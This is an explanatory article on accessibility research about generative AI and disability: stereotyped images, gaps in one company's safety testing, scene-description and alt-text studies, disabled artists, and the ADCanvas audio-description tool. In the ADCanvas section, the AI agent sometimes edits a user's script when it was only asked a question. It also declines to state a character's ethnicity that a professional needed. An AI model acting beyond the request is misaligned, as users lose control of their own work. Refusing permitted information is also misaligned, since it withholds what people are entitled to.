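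Researchers at Microsoft tried to improve the supply of pictures of disabled people. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked for three months with three organizations that were assembling their own image collections. One organization wanted pictures of well-dressed businesspeople, farmers and athletes instead of beggars on street corners, according to Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses*. Another of the organizations was Ottobock, a prosthetics manufacturer whose advertisements show people with limb differences dancing and traveling.

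This is closer to what Bennett has argued for than a guide for users, because the communities decide what a good picture is. But Ottobock sells prosthetics to the people it would be representing, so it has a commercial reason to prefer pictures of customers doing well. A collection also has no effect until a company trains a model on it, which depends on the company's staff.

### Disability in a company's safety tests

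For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on generative AI at a large technology company. They advertised through the company's email groups, received 81 completed screening questionnaires, and chose people with a wide range of jobs. Many participants were data scientists, product managers or safety analysts, whose decisions could affect disabled users even though accessibility was not their job. Seven of the 25 were disabled. In hour-long interviews, participants discussed one to three of their projects.

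Several had seen the same stereotypes as the focus groups. A research manager remembered an image model producing a picture of an angry old man in a wheelchair. A research engineer noticed that an early version of one model depicted too many people with cerebral palsy and too many in wheelchairs, and traced the problem to particular training data. Changing the data was complicated, and he never tried. He also thought the company's language models produced so many inspirational stories about disabled people because their designers had made them relentlessly positive.

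The company's tests were unlikely to catch such problems. A safety analyst said her team checked for gender, race and religion, but "we never focused on disability." Another analyst reviewed software for detecting people in images and video, which its developers had tested across gender, skin tone and age. When he asked whether they had also tested it on people with disabilities or bodily differences, they seemed confused. A researcher who suggested adding disability to test plans said teams usually ignored the idea or crossed it off, sometimes blaming a lack of resources.

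Even willing teams had trouble finding disabled participants and data about disabled people. One manager's team aimed for 10% disabled participants in its user studies, which in a study of 20 meant two people to represent every kind of disability. A data scientist had some unintelligible speech recordings. A coworker said they most likely came from people with speech disabilities, but nobody could confirm it or had a plan for using them, so the data scientist left them out. Leaving out such recordings can make a voice product worse for the people who already have the most trouble with it.

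It was also unclear who was responsible for disability issues. The company had long had accessibility guidelines, which resemble the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines and cover matters such as missing captions on conventional websites and apps. Its responsible AI guidelines were newer and more general, kept changing, and went through a separate review. Participants were often unsure which guidelines covered a demeaning picture of a disabled person, though it might seem to belong under responsible AI, and the company generally had no procedure for deciding. One safety analyst admitted that she had not asked in launch reviews whether a product worked with a screen reader, but she flagged accessibility problems when they looked "extra bad" to her.

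Divided ownership made this worse. One team might build a model, another might put it in an app, and an outside customer might use the app to make content. A manager said her software team and a hardware team passed an accessibility problem back and forth "like a hot potato."

### A safety filter and a blind user

The company's two sets of rules could also contradict each other. One team wanted to launch a feature that would let blind and low-vision people ask an AI model questions about an image. Responsible AI policy called for a safety classifier, software that blocks inputs and outputs it rates as inappropriate, such as pornography. Sighted people can look at such an image themselves, but a blind person has to ask what it shows, and the classifier blocks the answer. The safety analyst who described the case thought the company should go against its policy.

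His argument is strong if the company already lets sighted users see the image, because the classifier then only withholds the content from people who cannot see it. The company may have good reasons to keep explicit descriptions from children, but it could apply the same age limit to the picture and its description. The argument is weaker for images that users upload from elsewhere, because the company has not agreed to show those to anyone, and sighted people could use the feature to produce explicit text about a real person.

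This problem would count as unfair even under the narrow idea of fairness that Bennett and Keyes criticized, because the two users are looking for the same information and differ only in disability. But reviewers would have to think of comparing users by disability to find it, and the company's reviewers had been comparing people by race and gender. Moharana and colleagues do not report whether the team launched the feature or changed the filter.

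### Volunteers and budgets

Employees filled some of these gaps in their own time. An informal program recruited people from different identity groups, including disabled people, for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. An association of disabled employees collected complaints about products and pressed senior managers for accessibility goals. One manager discovered that the requirements for her new AI product did not mention accessibility. She added it, found people to run tests, and did this work unofficially for six months until the company created a role for it.

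Her persistence worked, but a safeguard is easy to lose when it depends on individual employees pushing for it. The same manager had found an accessibility expert to help her team, then lost that contact because of a reorganization and layoffs. Other participants no longer knew whom to ask.

The researchers do not name the company, but all six worked there and five list Google as their employer. Their position gave them access to safety analysts whom outsiders would struggle to interview, though some participants may have been guarded with colleagues. They usually spoke to only one person from a team and could not check that person's account against another's. Volunteers for such a study also tend to care about the subject, and one said she had signed up to make clear that the company needed to do better. The interviews are convincing evidence that these gaps existed in a company with established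 accessibility rules, but they cannot show how common the gaps are there or elsewhere.

Moharana and colleagues recommend checklists, disability training for safety staff, AI training for accessibility staff, and jobs that combine the two specialties. A checklist would help a reviewer who has no rule about screen readers, but it would not settle who pays for the testing. The research manager called that the fundamental question in every accessibility project he had worked on. He thought teams should include disabled users in the original budget instead of assuming somebody else would pay.

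## AI tools for access, views on regulation, and her present position

Bennett studies AI as a way to remove barriers, alongside her research on stereotypes in generated images and gaps in company safety tests. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 cover apps that describe a user's surroundings, alt text for AI-generated images, disabled artists' use of AI, and audio description, which narrates visual details for blind and low-vision audiences during gaps in the soundtrack.

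### Describing a user's surroundings

Blind readers in Bennett's 2017 caption study had little to compare a caption with, whereas people who photograph their own surroundings know more about what is in the picture. For *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave 16 blind and low-vision people an iPhone app for two weeks. The team, which included Bennett, built the app on image-analysis software that Microsoft's Seeing AI also used. After each description, participants recorded what they had wanted to know and rated their trust and satisfaction.

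The descriptions were often poor. Two researchers compared 316 of them with the photographs and judged that 114 did not match at all, 101 matched partly and 101 mostly matched. Participants' trust averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale, and their satisfaction 2.76 on a five-point scale. Participants gave higher trust ratings to more accurate descriptions, so they could to some extent tell the good ones from the bad.

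Participants rarely depended on the app alone. They took 78% of the photos in homes and used touch, memory or remaining sight to fill in what the app missed. When one woman photographed a church pew, the app described a wood cabinet with "a white device" on it. She worked out that the device was probably paper, and rated her trust in the mistaken description 3 out of 4. Participants also took 38 photos of things they already knew, such as a sink full of dishes, to find out what the app would get right.

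This is more encouraging than the 2017 result, but users lose the protection when they have no other information. Another woman, who wanted to enter a chapel alone, concluded that it was empty because the description mentioned no people. She was right, but software this unreliable could easily have missed someone. One man and a friend who also had impaired vision used the app to settle an argument about the view from a plane because they expected AI to be unbiased.

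Participants often chose the app to avoid troubling or embarrassing someone. One man photographed a hotel bed to see whether his roommate was in it, because he did not want to check by touch. These reasons will probably stay relevant longer than the accuracy scores, which come from software older than Be My AI and other image description tools built on large language models.

### Prompts as alt text

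In August 2023, Google Workspace was automatically using the prompt someone wrote to generate an AI image as the image's alt text. *From Provenance to Aberrations* (Das, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a prompt can serve as alt text.

Sixteen sighted people submitted images they had made, along with the prompts and their own alt text. Maitraye Das and Bennett wrote a second description of each image without reading the prompt, and a captioning model produced a third. The creators and 16 screen reader users then ranked the four texts from 1 (best) to 4, without source labels. The ranks below cover the 32 images that both groups judged.

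| Source of the alt text | Average length in characters | Average rank, creators | Average rank, screen reader users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and Bennett | 403 | 1.59 | 1.91 |
| Image's creator | 216 | 2.00 | 2.09 |
| Captioning model | 47 | 3.22 | 2.97 |
| Prompt | 99 | 3.18 | 3.03 |

One image shows why prompts did badly. Its creator asked for a pygmy hippo in the style of the Book of Kells, a medieval illuminated manuscript, and listed pigments such as indigo and "possibly lapis lazuli". The model put tiny avocados in the border, which only Das and Bennett's text, of the four, mentioned. The prompt omitted them because a prompt records only what someone asked for.

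The gap matters more when the model adds a stereotype. If a website used the prompt "a person with a disability" as alt text for a picture of someone in a wheelchair, a blind reader would not know that the model had added the wheelchair, and so could not object.

The rankings partly reflect length, since participants tended to prefer longer descriptions and the prompts were short. Tastes also differed, and one screen reader user ranked a prompt first because of its "gigantic fiery wings flapping through the cosmos". Prompts can also help people write alt text. One creator described starting from the prompt, rewording it as a description and correcting the details. This is more defensible than copying the prompt automatically, but it needs someone who can compare the text with the image.

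### Artists who use AI and artists who do not

For *Painting with Cameras and Drawing with Text* (2024), Bennett, Shelby and colleagues held 90-minute interviews with ten disabled people in the United States who do creative work. Participants could choose to appear under their own names because Bennett and her coauthors wanted to credit people directly. Bennett had previously criticized IDEO for leaving a disabled expert unnamed.

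Two of the ten did not use generative AI, and each removed a barrier by other means. Michelle Miles, a filmmaker, finds it hard to carry heavy cameras, so she fixed one above a petri dish and filmed paint mixing with other liquids. Meredith Clark, a leatherworker with repetitive stress injuries, had an order for 100 bookmarks. Clark timed how long it took to stamp each letter by hand, then decided to buy a single stamp with the whole design and make the bookmarks in batches of ten.

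Jules Dameron, another participant, is a Deaf director whose first language is American Sign Language. Dameron kept AI out of the art but used ChatGPT to write correspondence in English, because hearing people have long judged Deaf people by their written English. Four others used AI only for ideas and reference material. Jennifer Justice, a surrealist painter, asked Midjourney for a ghost town with tumbleweed, then for the same town at night. Before, she would have combined several photographs in her head.

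Three participants used AI in the work itself. Danielle Montour, who is blind, asked chatbots to draw a dog out of geometric shapes in several colors. Her embosser, which prints raised dots, varies the height of the dots with the strength of the color, so she could feel the ears and tail as different textures. She checked the results by touch or with other AI tools. M Eilo, an artist, used computer-generated training data because they could not travel to take the thousands of photographs that training an image model can require. Eilo, who is autistic, also built a wearable screen that showed their face behind digital masks, so they could meet people without eye contact.

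Bennett drew on these interviews in a talk at MIT, *Accessibility and Disability Considerations for Responsible AI*. In the abstract, she credits generative AI with relieving disabled people of some barriers and unwanted administrative work. She also worries about the downsides of using it as an accessibility tool when others favor it over hiring artists. The same artist could save time on email with a chatbot and lose a commission to an image generator, though ten interviews are too few to show how often either happens.

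### Audio description and ADCanvas

Blind people help produce audio description as well as use it. For *Made by People, Described by People* (*ACM Transactions on Accessible Computing*, 2025), Bennett, Amy Pavel and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals, eight of them blind or low-vision, who produce, write, narrate, mix or check descriptions for recorded media and live theater. The professionals considered a human touch fundamental to the service. They welcomed some automation but feared that other kinds would lower quality when advocates were asking for more culturally competent descriptions.

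Blind professionals also have trouble with editing software, which usually shows sound and video as bars on a timeline that the user drags with a mouse. A screen reader cannot convey this well, so many blind writers work with a sighted partner who answers questions about the picture. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an alternative, *ADCanvas*, and presented it at CHI in Barcelona that April. Bennett and Shaun Kane jointly supervised the project.

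ADCanvas has three connected parts:

- Keyboard shortcuts play, pause, rewind and advance the video. When it pauses, the system announces the time.
- A plain-text editor holds the script. Each entry has a start time, an end time and a line of description, all of which a screen reader can read.
- A conversational agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, answers questions about the video, finds silent gaps, and drafts or revises lines.

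When a writer selects a line in the script, the video jumps to that moment. If the writer asks the agent a question, the system sends it the current time in the video, the selected line, the rest of the script and the earlier conversation. In the researchers' example, a writer selects a line that mentions slippers and asks whether there is anything special about them. The agent replies that they resemble smiling faces. The writer does not have to explain which slippers she means, and another shortcut returns her to the line she was editing.

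She rewrites the line to mention the faces, then presses a key to hear a synthetic voice read it over the video. The line is slightly too long for the four-second gap, so she cuts "the edge of" from "sits on the edge of the bed" and plays it again. She can judge the fit by ear, without the timeline a sighted editor would use.

Twelve blind and low-vision people who made videos or worked in audio description tried the system in two-hour remote sessions. They corrected an AI-written script for a cooking video, wrote one for a short film in which the system had marked the gaps, and wrote another from scratch for a nature clip. One professional said, "now I can do everything." Ten of the 12 rated the system's usefulness 7 out of 7, and the other two rated it 6.

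The agent's most common fault was doing more than people had asked. Two researchers reviewed its 202 responses and found 18 that did not match the user's intention, mostly because it took an extra step, such as editing the script when someone had only asked a question. One man whose script had changed said, "Whoa...I did not tell you to do that." Participants proposed a lock on the script or a separate line for suggestions. Either would be fairly easy to add and would help even if the underlying model improved.

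False answers were rarer, making up four of the 68 responses to questions about the video. But participants usually checked the agent by asking it more questions. One man noticed that the draft script jumped from batter to a finished cake. He asked how the cake had been baked, learned that the recipe used a microwave, and asked whether the video showed one. It did not; the instructions appeared only as on-screen text, and he had the agent add them. His questions revealed an omission, but they could miss a mistake that the agent repeated consistently.

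The agent also refused to state a character's ethnicity, which one professional considered "crucially important" to describe. When he asked about skin tone instead, it answered "light to medium", in line with the rule most of Bennett's 2021 interviewees favored. A professional describer may still need to know more, and a film's credits or makers would be a better source than the agent's guess.

The high ratings should be read with caution. None of the test videos had dialogue to work around, although fitting narration between lines of speech is a large part of the job. The study also did not compare ADCanvas with another tool or ask audiences to judge the finished scripts. Asked how likely they were to use such a tool, 11 participants answered 7 out of 7 and one answered 6. Yet one of them, a professional narrator and quality checker, said he would "probably boycott" it in professional settings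 because it might replace blind workers and lower quality. A single rating does not show whether someone could want the tool for their own videos but oppose it at work.

### Views on law and regulation

Bennett discussed policy in *Centering Disability Rights in US Tech Policy 35 Years After ADA* (Aboulafia, 2025), a Tech Policy Press podcast conversation from July 2025. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), signed in 1990, is the main US law against disability discrimination. The other guests were Maitreya Shah of the American Association of People with Disabilities and Blake Reid, a law professor at the University of Colorado.

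Bennett said she was not a legal expert, but as she understands it, a law like the ADA gives disabled people equal opportunities when they use something directly. AI can also harm people who never use it. If a model produces false or demeaning material about disability, people who see it may treat disabled people worse. Her image studies show that models produce such material, though they do not measure how it changes anyone's behavior. The harm would be hard to pursue under a law that depends on individual complaints, because many people see the material and no one disabled person can easily trace the harm to a particular picture.

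Shah described a more direct harm that accessible design would not fix. In a lawsuit against Workday, which makes hiring software, a man said he had applied for about 100 jobs through its platform and received only rejections, some in the middle of the night. He could use the website but objected to how the software had screened him.

Bennett also said that the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines had not caught up with generative AI, because neither the developer nor the user can predict what an AI model will produce. The avocados in the hippo picture are a small example. A developer can write alt text for a fixed picture before publishing a page, but a person or software has to describe a generated picture after it is made. She called for new guidance but did not say what it should require.

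Bennett described her view of companies' role as idealistic. She wants them to drive development because they have the money to build tools for many people and adapt them to individual needs, but she wants the public and civil society to decide when that development is appropriate. She sees possible conflicts of interest when companies control data or set the rules themselves.

This is a notable position for a Google employee to take in public, though she did not propose a particular law or regulator. Her concern also applies to research. Google staff supervised the ADCanvas study of a tool that runs on Google's models. The ADCanvas paper reports the unrequested edits and the boycott remark, but outside researchers would be better placed to test whether such a tool causes blind people to lose work.

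Reid argued that the way advocates frame a harm affects what they can do about it. Bias in a language model's output and disabled prisoners' lack of contact with the outside world are both disability issues, but they involve different laws and technologies. His main example was film. Silent movies employed deaf actors and were accessible to deaf audiences, and sound ended both. Closed captions later made films accessible to deaf audiences again, but solving that part of the problem removed much of the pressure to address the rest.

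Audio description could follow the same course. Fully automatic narration could ease the shortage of described videos but weaken blind people's place in the trade. A tool like ADCanvas might strengthen it, provided employers use the tool to hire blind writers and not to replace them. Reid added that AI exclusion is often hard to detect, which makes it hard to campaign against.

Neither this conversation nor the abstract of Bennett's MIT talk takes up extinction risk, loss of control or AI alignment.

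### Present position

In the July 2025 conversation, Bennett said she worked in Google Research's human-centered AI organization, and Tech Policy Press gave her title as senior research scientist. The University of Washington Information School's faculty directory gives it as Staff Research Scientist and lists her specializations as accessibility, critical computing and responsible AI.

She also helps run her field's conferences. With Kane, Kristen Shinohara and Martez Mott, she edited the proceedings of ASSETS 2025, a conference on computers and accessibility held in Denver that October. The volume includes *Expanding Norms, Negotiating Bodies* (Brody, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), a study of how disabled artists use creative tools. The same year, according to dblp, she took part in a CHI panel on why accessibility research and industry practice often fail to inform each other. Her biography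 for the MIT talk mentions awards from leading publication venues and funding agencies without naming them.
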